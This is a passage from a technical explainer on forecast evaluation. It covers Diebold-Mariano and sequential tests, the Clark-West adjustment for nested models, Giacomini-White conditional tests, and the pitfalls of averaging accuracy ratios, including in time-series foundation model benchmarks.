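Besides reporting the differential's autocorrelations, an analyst can run a unit-root test, as Coroneo and Iacone suggest. Its null hypothesis is that shocks to the differential never fade. The test didn't reject a unit root in the differentials against either benchmark at horizons of one to four quarters. This is a warning but doesn't prove there is a unit root, because the test has little power with 44 observations. A rejection wouldn't make the DM test safe either, because the DM test loses power long before ρ reaches one.

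Changing the benchmark helps more. Coroneo and Iacone don't report a no-change forecast, but their summary statistics allow a rough estimate of its MSE with the formula 2σ²(1 − ρ) from the section on benchmarks. Inflation had a standard deviation of 0.92 and correlations of 0.926 and 0.821 with its values one and two quarters earlier. Repeating the latest inflation rate would therefore have given an MSE of about 0.13 one quarter ahead and 0.31 two quarters ahead, compared with 0.135 and 0.350 for the autoregression.

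The ratios of 0.37 and 0.59 would then have been slightly above one. The actual values mainly reflect how badly a ten-year average forecasts inflation in the next few months. Because the ratios are such weak evidence about the candidate, the DM test's difficulty with the naive benchmark matters less.

A longer sample is the obvious remedy, but it is often impractical. At an autocorrelation of 0.85, about 490 quarters, or more than 120 years, would be needed to match the information in 40 independent quarters. Doubling the simulated sample to 100 forecasts reduced false rejections at φ = 0.9 from 23 to 18 per cent and raised power at φ = 0.8 from 9 to 14 per cent. Coroneo and Iacone mention a test designed for strongly autocorrelated data, but it requires more observations than most forecast comparisons have.

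### Sequential tests

Sequential tests avoid the long-run variance altogether. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, developed one for forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as whether it will rain. It works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with a capital of 1 and, before each outcome, bets that the candidate will have the lower loss. After the outcome, the capital is multiplied by

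1 − λd,

where λ sets the size of the bet and must be small enough that the capital can never become negative.

Under the null hypothesis, the candidate is never expected to do better than the benchmark, given everything known beforehand. No bet then has an expected profit, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, and reaching 20 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level. This holds however persistent the past differentials were, because it depends only on the expected result of the next bet.

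The analyst may also check the capital after every outcome and stop at any time. Doing this with ordinary tests can cause too many false rejections. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, commonly used tests at the 5 per cent level rejected a true null up to 15 per cent of the time when the analyst could stop early.

Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that the price is lower power. The eight-quarter example shows how high it can be. Take absolute errors, and let each bet risk at most a quarter of the capital. In every quarter both forecasts were on the same side of the outcome, so the differential was as large as the gap between the forecasts allowed, and each bet won or lost the full quarter. Five wins and three losses give

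1.25⁵ × 0.75³ = 1.29,

which is nowhere near 20. If the same eight quarters kept repeating, the capital would first reach 20 in the 85th quarter. The DM test on squared errors would reject after about 20.

### Why the losses need a limit

The bets are safe only if the analyst knows in advance how large the differential could be. Without a limit, a rare large loss could outweigh a long run of small wins, and no finite sample can rule one out. Coroneo and Iacone expect this condition to restrict the use of sequential tests.

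Requiring a limit on the loss differential is more restrictive for some losses than for others. For absolute errors, the differential can't exceed the distance between the two forecasts, which is known before the outcome. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Sequential model confidence sets* that CRPS and quantile-loss differentials have similar limits, but squared-error differentials do not. A squared-error differential also grows with the distance between the outcome and the forecasts' midpoint, and that distance has no limit. A sequential test is therefore easier to use with a CRPS ratio than with an RMSE ratio. For squared errors, the analyst needs a further assumption about the tails, such as normal errors.

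Henzi and Ziegel test the null hypothesis that the benchmark is at least as good in every period, so a rejection shows only that the candidate was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test of Henzi and Ziegel's null would reject it in this forecaster's favour. Choe and Ramdas instead test whether one forecaster is better on average up to each date, and give an interval for the average differential that stays valid however often the analyst checks it.

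Their main method needs a single limit that holds in all periods. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by dividing each differential by its own limit, but this changes what the test measures. In the eight-quarter example with absolute errors, every rescaled differential has the same size, so the test only counts wins, of which the candidate has five out of eight. The benchmark's large miss in quarter five counts no more than a miss of 0.3. *e-Values for Real-Time Residential Electricity Demand Forecast Model Selection* (2024) passes differences in absolute error through an S-shaped curve, which has a similar side effect because it compresses the largest differences.

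Sequential tests also have a narrower scope than the DM test. Choe and Ramdas average the differentials expected in each period given the conditions at the time. If inflation has been far below its ten-year average for two years, those conditions already favour the autoregression. Their method could correctly find that the autoregression was better suited to 2010 to 2020 without establishing that it is better in the long run. The DM test is meant to assess long-run performance, but here it has only four or five effective observations.

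*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) uses a test that searches many intervals and horizons for an episode in which the candidate was more accurate, and adjusts the critical value for the search. A rejection means that the candidate was more accurate somewhere in the sample. The test may suit a candidate whose gains in accuracy are concentrated in one episode, but a rejection doesn't show that the overall ratio reflects a steady advantage.

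Longer horizons weaken sequential tests further. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) explains that the usual approach splits forecasts made h periods ahead into h separate sequences, so that each outcome is known before the next bet in its sequence. Choe and Ramdas compared two ways of correcting rain forecasts for Brussels. The capital against the null of no better average accuracy was above 100 one day ahead but only 0.2 two days ahead. Against Henzi and Ziegel's stricter null, it was above 100 at both horizons. With 44 quarterly forecasts made eight quarters ahead, each sequence would have only five or six.

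## What a ratio says about the underlying model and about later periods

A study that reports r = 0.90 may use it to support any of three claims: that the candidate's forecasts were more accurate over the evaluation sample, that its model is closer to the process that generates the data, or that its method will be more accurate next time. The ratio does establish the first claim. Evidence for the second isn't necessarily evidence for the third, because a model can include the right predictors and still forecast badly if their coefficients are hard to estimate.

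### The cost of extra coefficients

The conflict is clearest with nested models. An autoregression for inflation is nested in a model that adds unemployment, because setting the unemployment coefficient to zero turns the larger model into the smaller one. In this example, the smaller model is the benchmark and the larger one is the candidate.

If the extra predictors are useless, their true coefficients are zero. Forecasters don't know this and must estimate the coefficients from R past observations, so the estimates differ slightly from zero by chance. An average of R observations has variance σ²/R, where σ² is the variance of the surprises, and each extra coefficient adds roughly that much to the expected squared error. Therefore, k useless predictors raise the larger model's expected MSE by a fraction of about k/R.

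With k = 5 and R = 100, useless predictors raise the expected MSE by 5 per cent, so the expected RMSE ratio is √1.05 ≈ 1.02. A ratio of exactly one is therefore some evidence for the larger model.

Useful predictors have to earn back the same cost. These are approximate expected RMSE ratios for a candidate with five extra predictors:

| Share of the benchmark's error variance that the predictors explain | R = 40 | R = 100 | R = 400 | Coefficients known |
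|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 3% | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the middle row, the larger model is the true one, but it forecasts worse than the smaller model until R reaches about 160. If forecasters refit it to a growing history, its ratio in an early evaluation sample will understate how well it forecasts later.

The k/R rule is only approximate. Clark and West (2006) simulated monthly share returns with one useless predictor and R = 120 in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*. Under the rule, adding the predictor should raise the MSE of 18 by 0.15, but the average increase was 0.24. Their predictor changed slowly, which probably made errors in its coefficient raise the MSE more.

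### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West proposed a way to remove this cost before testing. Write f₁ and e₁ for the benchmark's forecast and error, and f₂ and e₂ for the candidate's. Both errors refer to the same outcome, so e₂ = e₁ − (f₂ − f₁). Squaring this and subtracting e₁² gives the loss differential:

d = (f₂ − f₁)² − 2e₁(f₂ − f₁).

If the extra predictors are useless, e₁ is close to a pure surprise, which is unrelated to anything known beforehand, including the gap between the forecasts. The second term then averages about zero. The first term is positive whenever the forecasts differ, and its average is the cost of estimating the extra coefficients. Subtracting it leaves

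adjusted d = −2e₁(f₂ − f₁).

The adjusted differential is negative when the candidate's forecast is on the same side of the benchmark's forecast as the outcome. The Clark-West statistic is the average adjusted differential divided by its standard error. The test is one-sided and rejects the smaller model at the 5 per cent level when the statistic is below −1.645.

Clark and West applied the test to US output growth and share returns. The benchmark for growth is an autoregression, to which the candidate adds four lags of an activity index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The benchmark for returns is a constant, to which the candidate adds the ratio of dividends to share prices. A rolling window drops old observations to keep R fixed, while an expanding window keeps them all.

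| Forecasts | Benchmark MSE | Candidate MSE | RMSE ratio | DM | Average squared gap | Clark-West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 80 quarters, rolling | 3.89 | 3.93 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.09 | −2.07 |
| Growth, 80 quarters, expanding | 3.80 | 3.67 | 0.98 | −0.25 | 1.01 | −2.07 |
| Returns, 492 months, rolling | 18.92 | 19.57 | 1.02 | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Returns, 492 months, expanding | 18.91 | 19.14 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.68 | −1.17 |

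In the first row the candidate was slightly less accurate than the benchmark, yet the Clark-West test rejects the benchmark. The rejection is good evidence that the activity index contains information about growth. But it gave a forecaster in 2005 no reason to prefer the rolling candidate, because its forecasts had been no better.

The adjusted MSE is useful only for the test. Subtracting 1.09 from 3.93 gives 2.84, but the resulting ratio, √(2.84 / 3.89) = 0.85, overstates the accuracy of the candidate's forecasts because the gap between the forecasts contains any real signal as well as noise. If the candidate's coefficients were exactly right, e₁ would equal the surprise plus the gap, and the adjusted differential would average twice the true gain. Here the k/R rule predicts that estimation error adds only about 0.23 to the MSE. The rest of the 1.09 may be signal, or extra noise from fitting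 the model to the volatile 1970s.

### Why the DM statistic is not normal for nested models

If the extra predictors are useless and both forecasters know the true coefficients, their forecasts are identical, so d is zero in every period and the DM statistic is zero divided by zero. Estimated models approach this case as R grows, with the average differential and its standard error shrinking together. The statistic's distribution then depends on the remaining estimation errors and is generally not normal. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* calls this the variance degeneracy problem.

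Kenneth West's 1996 theory for forecasts from estimated models doesn't cover this case. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out the distribution in 2001. For one-step forecasts whose errors have a constant variance, the distribution depends on the number of extra predictors, the size of P relative to R, and whether the estimation window rolls or expands.

The Clark-West statistic isn't exactly normal either, but Clark and West checked 400 combinations of predictors and sample sizes for each type of window. In nearly all of them, a test at the nominal 10 per cent level had a true size between 5 and 10 per cent. They say they have no proof that this always holds.

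In their simulations of one-step forecasts with useless predictors, the one-sided Clark-West test at the 10 per cent level had a median rejection rate of 8.0 per cent across 48 settings, compared with 0.8 per cent for the DM test.

Some authors deliberately use the DM test for nested models because it is conservative. Clark explains in the software forum thread *DMARIANO* that if the test still rejects the small model, that is a good sign that the larger one is more accurate in a sample of that size. He limits this advice to short horizons, and his simulations with West support that limit. With 120 forecasts made 12 months ahead and R = 240, the DM test was no longer conservative. It rejected the small model 9 to 10 per cent of the time when the larger model's extra predictors were useless. The Clark-West test did so about 17 per cent of the time.

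A failure to reject means much less. In another simulation of share returns, the extra predictor was real but very weak. These are the rejection rates for one-sided tests at the 10 per cent level with a rolling window of 120 months:

| Forecasts scored | DM | Clark-West |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| 360 | 0.6% | 18.0% |
| 720 | 0.1% | 24.1% |

The DM test became less likely to favour the true model as the evidence accumulated, but this was not a malfunction. The coefficients in the simulation imply that the predictor lowers the MSE by about 0.03, while estimating its coefficient adds roughly 0.25. The true model therefore produced worse forecasts, and more data made that clearer. (Clark and West's text puts the predictor's gain at about 5 per cent of the MSE, but their coefficients imply about 0.2 per cent.)

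### Comparing methods instead of models

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that a forecaster should care about the errors of the forecasts actually issued. They compare forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, an estimation procedure and a data window. A large, correctly specified model may therefore forecast less accurately than a small, misspecified one whose coefficients are easier to estimate.

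They keep R limited while P grows. Estimation error then never disappears, so the forecasts of nested models don't become identical and the DM statistic can be approximately normal. Their null hypothesis is also different. It says that two nested methods are equally accurate, which happens when the extra predictors reduce forecast error by exactly as much as estimating their coefficients increases it. If the extra predictors were useless, the larger model would be less accurate.

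The window is part of the method, so a result for R = 60 may not hold for R = 120. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that repeating a test with different windows can produce spurious findings, and they propose tests that account for this repetition.

Giacomini and White also propose a conditional test of whether anything known today predicts which forecast will be more accurate. For example, an analyst might check whether the latest loss differential helps predict the next one. The published version, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006), adds a two-step rule that uses current information to choose a forecast for a particular future date. This rule addresses the forecaster's decision more directly than a ratio does.

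However, exact conditional equality is a very unlikely hypothesis. For squared errors, the expected differential given current information is

(f₁ − f₂) × (2 × expected outcome − f₁ − f₂).

If the forecasts differ, this is zero only when the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, study this condition, and McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, illustrates how strange it is. If Morgan Stanley's inflation forecast were conditionally as accurate as J.P. Morgan's, expected inflation would have to be midway between the two forecasts every month. Morgan Stanley's forecast could also be conditionally as accurate as Goldman Sachs's only if J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs always issued identical forecasts.

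Since the hypothesis is almost certainly false, a useful test should reject it often. In McCracken's simulations with fewer than 1,000 forecasts, the test generally rejected it less than 25 per cent of the time when the estimation window differed from the one that would make the methods equally accurate. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that current information does not help in choosing a forecast.

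### McCracken's objection to a fixed window

Giacomini and White's theory was also meant to cover a fixed window, in which the forecaster estimates the model only once. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the DM statistic grows without limit even though the null hypothesis is true.

McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compares two forecasters of independent outcomes with mean μ and variance one. The first always predicts zero, and the second always predicts the average of the first R outcomes. The first forecaster's expected squared error is 1 + μ² and the second's is 1 + 1/R, so they are equal when μ = 1/√R.

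With R = 25, μ is 0.2. But the second forecaster sees only one set of 25 outcomes and uses their average forever. If it happens to be 0.3, the forecast is 0.1 from the true mean while zero is 0.2 away, so the expected differential is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 in every later period. If it is 0.5, the expected differential is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05 in every later period. The typical DM statistics are:

| Forecasts scored | First average is 0.3 | First average is 0.5 |
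|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | −5.0 | 5.0 |

The two methods are equally accurate on average across all possible estimation samples. Within any one history, however, the same estimation error affects every forecast, so the differentials stay correlated no matter how far apart in time they are. These differentials are stationary, so McCracken uses them as a counterexample to Diebold's claim that a stationary differential is enough for the DM statistic to be approximately normal.

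The objection matters for claims about the method. Someone who will keep using the forecast of 0.3 can reasonably conclude that it is better than zero. But even 10,000 forecasts from one fitted model contain only one draw of its estimation error, so they don't measure how well the method would do if someone refitted the model. A rolling window supplies new estimates over time, so the large-sample theory applies, although the differentials remain correlated for up to R − 1 periods.

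The same evaluation sample can therefore serve several purposes, each with its own null hypothesis:

| Question | Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Do the extra predictors contain any information? | Clark-West, or DM with Clark and McCracken's critical values | Their true coefficients are zero |
| Does one method forecast better on average, including its estimation error? | DM with a rolling window | The forecasts issued have equal expected losses |
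| Does current information show which method will do better next time? | Giacomini and White's conditional test | Nothing known today predicts the differential |

### Using the full sample to compare models

For the first of these questions, holding back data is wasteful. This is the core of Diebold's argument for comparing models with the full sample. Suppose there are 200 observations, and one extra predictor explains 5 per cent of the benchmark's error variance. A t-test on its coefficient can use all 200. An out-of-sample comparison might use the first 100 to estimate the coefficient and the other 100 to score the forecasts. Ignoring signs, the typical statistics would be roughly:

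| Test | Observations tested | Typical statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sample t-test | 200 | 3.2 |
| Clark-West | 100 | 2.0 |
| DM | 100 | 0.8 |

The full-sample test would usually detect the predictor, and the DM test usually wouldn't. Giacomini and White accept this reasoning when the aim is to test for a stable relationship. They cite work by Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian showing that out-of-sample tests for such a relationship lose information and power.

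The case for out-of-sample tests is stronger when the relationship may change or the researcher has tried many specifications. A full-sample regression can fit accidental patterns, and it can average a strong relationship in the 1970s with no relationship since then. Diebold's argument is persuasive for a fixed pair of regressions and a stable economy, but a full-sample t-test still doesn't show whether including the predictor will improve the next forecast.

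### Does the advantage last?

Even a method that really was better on average may lose its advantage when economic relationships change. Giacomini and White list causes of such changes, including new regulations, new technology and changes in how statistical agencies measure a series.

In *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, Stock and Watson (2003) examined whether interest rates, share prices and other indicators had a lasting advantage in predicting growth and inflation. Their data covered seven countries from 1959 to 1999, with up to 38 indicators according to the working-paper version. Some indicators predicted well in some countries and periods, but an indicator's past success was largely unrelated to its later performance.

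This finding has a practical consequence for reading a ratio. Suppose an indicator had a ratio of 0.85 in one period, the average across all indicators was 1.02, and the average and spread of the ratios stay the same in the next period. If ratios in successive periods have a correlation of c, the best linear prediction of the indicator's next ratio is

1.02 + c × (0.85 − 1.02).

With c = 0 this is 1.02, so the earlier success would be no reason to expect an improvement over the benchmark. Even with c = 0.5 it is 0.94, a much smaller improvement than 0.85.

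Expert forecasts have had the same problem. An influential study with data up to the early 1990s found that the Federal Reserve forecast inflation and output more accurately than several commercial forecasters. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico conclude in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* that the advantage of the Fed and professional forecasters came from the 1970s and early 1980s. They found that no forecast for the next two decades beat "tossing a coin" beyond the first quarter. The Survey of Professional Forecasters results for 1985 to 2007 fit this pattern, since the survey clearly beat the autoregressions only in the current quarter.

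One reason may be that less of the variation was predictable. According to research cited by Agyekum and Obese, US inflation became harder to forecast after the mid-1980s because its persistent component shrank relative to its transitory one. This change raises the lowest achievable ratio, so an equally skilful forecaster would have a smaller advantage over a mean forecast.

The inflation surge after the pandemic moved ratios in the opposite direction and produced the advantage that Chernis and colleagues found for US inflation. Over their 92 quarters, the regression tree's RMSE ratio was 0.910, so its sum of squared errors was about 508, compared with about 613 for the benchmark. If the whole difference came from the eight quarters of 2021 and 2022, the ratio for the previous 84 quarters would be exactly one, and an evaluation that ended in 2020 would have found no improvement instead of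 9 per cent.

### Plotting accuracy over time

A cumulative loss-difference plot can reveal this kind of concentration. It shows the running total of d from the first period to each later date. The line falls when the candidate has a lower loss than the benchmark, rises when its loss is higher, and stays flat when the two are about equal. A steady advantage makes the line fall at a steady rate, while an advantage from a single episode appears as one sharp drop.

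In the earlier example of 40 quarters, the expected differential was −0.4 for the first 20 quarters and zero afterwards. Apart from noise, the line falls to −8 by quarter 20 and then stays flat. A candidate with an expected differential of −0.2 throughout would also finish at −8, but its line would still be falling. Both candidates would have the same ratio against the same benchmark, but only the second would have beaten it on average over the last 20 quarters.

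Noise can also produce convincing slopes, so Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed the fluctuation test in 2010. It calculates a local DM statistic for every window of m consecutive periods:

F = (average d in the window) / (σ̂ / √m),

where σ̂² is the long-run variance estimated from the whole evaluation sample. The null hypothesis is that the forecasts are equally accurate in every period. Because the analyst is looking for the most extreme of many windows, the critical value is larger than 1.96. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, it is about 2.8 when each window covers half the sample and about 3.0 when it covers three-tenths.

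In the 40-quarter example with m = 20, the expected value of F for the first window is about −2.8 when the variance estimate uses a bandwidth of 4 and about −2.5 when it uses a bandwidth of 9. The candidate's advantage in the first half was large, but the shift inflates σ̂, so the test would detect that advantage only about half the time with a bandwidth of 4 and less often with a bandwidth of 9.

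A rejection doesn't prove that relative accuracy changed, because a large, constant advantage can also push F past the critical value. The analyst has to look at the path of F to tell these cases apart. If F was extreme only during an inflation surge, the candidate's value over the next ten years depends largely on whether there is another surge, which the test can't predict.

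## Averaging many ratios and picking the best of many

A forecasting method may have a ratio for each of dozens of series at several horizons. Its developers usually want to summarise these ratios in one number or highlight the best one. The summary can mislead because it depends on the kind of average used, and the best ratio can mislead because it partly reflects luck.

### Pooling and averaging

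The simplest summary is the candidate's total loss over all series divided by the benchmark's total. Series with large values then dominate the ratio. In the American business forecasts scored by Mincer and Zarnowitz, set E had an MSE ratio of 1.18 for national product and 2.48 for investment. Pooling the losses gives (279 + 8.6) / (237 + 3.5) = 1.20, so the poor investment forecasts barely affect the result.

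Pooling makes sense when the losses add up to something a user cares about, such as the total shortage of hospital beds across a country. Otherwise it is usually better to compute a ratio for each series and average the ratios. For set E, the arithmetic mean is 1.83 and the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n ratios, is 1.71.

The geometric mean of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1, which avoids the lopsidedness noted earlier. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, and it is still 1.25 if the candidate and the benchmark are swapped, so each forecaster appears to be 25 per cent worse than the other.

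The geometric mean also ranks candidates in the same order whatever the benchmark, because

geometric mean of ratios = (geometric mean of candidate's scores) / (geometric mean of benchmark's scores).

A new benchmark changes only the denominator, which is the same for every candidate. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, credit this result to Fleming and Wallace (1986). It resolves the earlier example of two states, in which model A scored 10 and 40, model B scored 20 and 30, and the choice of baseline decided which had the better arithmetic mean:

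| | Geometric mean, baseline X | Geometric mean, baseline Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Model B | 0.87 | 0.71 |

A's geometric mean is now 18 per cent below B's with either baseline. But both models have an average score of 25, so a user who cares about total error has no reason to prefer A. A's geometric mean is lower because halving a small error reduces the geometric mean by the same factor as halving a large one.

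When some series have more forecasts than others, the average can be weighted. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes a measure by Davydenko and Fildes that takes the geometric mean of the series' mean-absolute-error ratios and accounts for the number of forecasts per series. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) applies the same idea to MSE ratios for 525 series, each with 121 to 132 forecasts per horizon.

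### Very small errors and short tests

A single ratio of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however bad the other forecasts were. If the benchmark's error is zero, the ratio is undefined. Near-zero errors also distort the mean, though less severely. If 99 of 100 tasks had a ratio of one and the other had a ratio of a millionth, the geometric mean would be 13 per cent below one.

Shchur and colleagues limit the effect of extreme ratios by clipping, which replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 100 with 100. The single extreme ratio would then lower the mean by 4.5 per cent. However, once any ratio is clipped, the ranking can depend on the choice of benchmark.

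Clipping doesn't help when small errors are common, as they are for products that rarely sell. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) shows that short test samples make the distribution of scores very skewed. Average ranks, medians and win rates can then favour a misspecified model.

The geometric mean can fail for the same reason. Suppose a shop sells none of a product in 90 per cent of months and ten units in the rest. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 1, which has an expected MSE of 9. A rival who always forecasts 0.1 has an expected MSE of 9.81, so the rival's MSE ratio should be 1.09. With many such products, the results would be:

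| Months tested per product | Products on which the rival has the lower MSE | Geometric mean of the rival's MSE ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 39% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 6% | 1.08 |

With 20 months, the rival was worse on most products but still appeared 39 per cent better overall. About one product in eight had no sales during the test, and on those the rival's MSE was a hundredth of the correct forecaster's.

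Corani and colleagues recommend the mean scaled score, which divides each series' average score by a scaling factor and takes the arithmetic mean. In their experiments on products with irregular demand, the same model had the best mean scaled score under different scaling factors. This summary seems safer when each series has only a few test periods, though the geometric mean's symmetry is more attractive when every series has a long test.

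### Why averaging case-by-case ratios is improper

Some analysts compute a ratio for each forecast and then average the ratios. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) notes that skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters may gain by misreporting what they believe.

Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent every day and the benchmark always says 20 per cent. Its Brier score is 0.64 on a rainy day and 0.04 on a dry one. Dividing by these numbers makes the same candidate loss count 16 times as much on a dry day as on a rainy one. The probability of rain with the lowest expected ratio is

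(0.3 / 0.64) / (0.3 / 0.64 + 0.7 / 0.04) = 0.026.

| Forecast | Reported chance of rain | Expected average of daily ratios | Ratio of expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 1.80 | 0.95 |
| Benchmark | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hedged | 2.6% | 0.46 | 1.30 |

The average of daily ratios ranks the three forecasts in exactly the wrong order. The third forecaster is hedging. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) defines hedging, for probability forecasts, as improving an expected score by reporting something other than one's true beliefs.

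Dividing by the benchmark's loss multiplies the candidate's score by a weight that depends on the outcome. The weight is largest for outcomes the benchmark predicted well, so a forecaster gains by shifting probability towards them. The two normal inflation forecasts scored earlier show the same distortion. Their CRPS ratios in two periods averaged 0.86, while the ratio of their average scores was 1.09.

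Dividing one average loss by another largely avoids this problem. In a long sample, the benchmark's average loss is nearly constant, so no single outcome affects the weights much. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) finds that skill scores built from average losses preserve the ranking of forecasts and still favour the right forecast, at least in large test samples. The problem remains when ratios are averaged over many series with only two or three test periods each, because a single outcome can then change the benchmark's average loss substantially.

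### When models skip dates

The epidemic forecast hubs discussed earlier compare models in pairs because teams miss weeks. Suppose a baseline and two models have these scores:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Model A | 8 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Model B | 9 | 9 | None | None |

B's average score divided by the baseline's is 9 / 25 = 0.36, but the ratio is this low only because B has no forecasts for the hard weeks. Over the weeks that B and the baseline both forecast, the ratio is 0.90. A's ratio to the baseline is 0.96 over all four weeks, so B still looks better than A, even though A had the lower score in both weeks when A and B both made forecasts.

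The hubs' relative score uses all the pairs. For each model, it takes the geometric mean of the model's ratios to every model, including a ratio of one to itself, and then divides by the baseline's geometric mean:

- A: (1 × 0.889 × 0.96)^(1/3) = 0.949
- B: (1 × 1.125 × 0.90)^(1/3) = 1.004
- Baseline: (1 × 1.042 × 1.111)^(1/3) = 1.050

The relative scores are 0.90 for A and 0.96 for B, so A now ranks first. Neither score equals the model's actual ratio to the baseline on the weeks it entered. Each combines three mutually inconsistent pairwise ratios, and adding a fourth model could change both scores.

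*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) points out that if no forecasts are missing, the relative score is the model's average score divided by the baseline's. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) considers this score a reasonable way to handle missing forecasts. It adds that when two models share no forecasts, the score implicitly estimates how each would have done on the ones it missed.

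### Benchmarks for foundation models

Rankings of time-series foundation models are also based on averages of ratios. These models learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without refitting. In these rankings, a "benchmark" is a set of test tasks, and the reference forecast is the seasonal naive.

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) divides 144,000 series into 97 tasks, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length. It divides a model's MASE and CRPS on each task by those of the seasonal naive forecast, then takes the geometric mean of each ratio over all 97 tasks. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for 98 tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Shchur and colleagues' fev-bench has 100 tasks and reports one minus the clipped geometric mean as a skill score.

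The rule gives each task equal weight, but similar tasks can still dominate the average. In GIFT-Eval, 21 combinations of dataset and frequency each appear at three forecast lengths, so they account for 63 of the 97 tasks. Fev-bench avoids this by not repeating a dataset at several lengths. Pooling losses within a task can also give its series unequal weight. Shchur and colleagues point out that the quantile loss commonly used in these benchmarks gives more weight to series with large values, so they rescale each series.

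Qiao and colleagues found that rankings changed when they computed a ratio for each variable instead of each task. They regard the right level as an open question. The choice depends on whether the user cares about a typical dataset or a typical variable. Computing a ratio for each variable gives a dataset with hundreds of variables far more influence.

Fev-bench also reports win rates, which are the average share of tasks on which a model beats another model. These are some of its results for quantile forecasts:

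| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

TabPFN-TS wins less often than FlowState but reduces errors more on average. A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, and it can change when someone adds another model to the comparison.

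Chronos-2 leads TiRex by 4.7 percentage points in skill, so its average error is 8 per cent lower (0.527 / 0.574 = 0.92).

Some scores in such tables don't come from the model named in the row. If a model crashes on a task, fev-bench gives it the seasonal naive's score. If a model's developers report that it trained on a task's data, it gets the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Moirai-2.0 got Chronos-Bolt's score on 28 per cent of tasks. Leaving out Moirai-2.0 and removing the affected tasks, rather than substituting scores, did not change the ranking of the other models.

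The leading scores are now close together. In September, *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reported that its larger model ranked third on GIFT-Eval, within 4 per cent of the best model that had not trained on the test data. In October, *TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) achieved the best scores among all submissions to TIME and fev-bench. It uses a coding agent to improve how an existing model, TimesFM 3.0, prepares its inputs and corrects its outputs. On TIME, this lowered the average MASE ratio by 1.5 per cent, from 0.640 to 0.630.

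### Resampling the tasks

Whether a gap of 1 or 2 per cent would hold for a different set of tasks depends on how much it varies from task to task. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for a model with a standard neural-network design and three leading competitors.

They used a cluster bootstrap, which builds imaginary benchmarks by drawing from the real one with replacement. Tasks from the same dataset and frequency share data, so they drew them together as a cluster. They also kept the original numbers of clusters with one and three forecast lengths. For each of 10,000 imaginary benchmarks, they computed both models' geometric means on the same tasks and divided one by the other. The middle 95 per cent of these ratios gives the interval. On GIFT-Eval the results were:

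| Competitor | MASE ratio | 95% interval | CRPS ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.013 | 0.987 to 1.041 | 0.995 | 0.965 to 1.022 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.003 | 0.977 to 1.032 | 0.985 | 0.958 to 1.012 |
| Timer-S1 | 1.020 | 0.982 to 1.062 | 0.995 | 0.963 to 1.031 |

All six intervals include 1, so the data don't establish which model is better in any of these comparisons. They don't establish a tie either, because none of the intervals lies entirely between 0.97 and 1.03, the range suggested earlier as an example of practical equality, although several come close.

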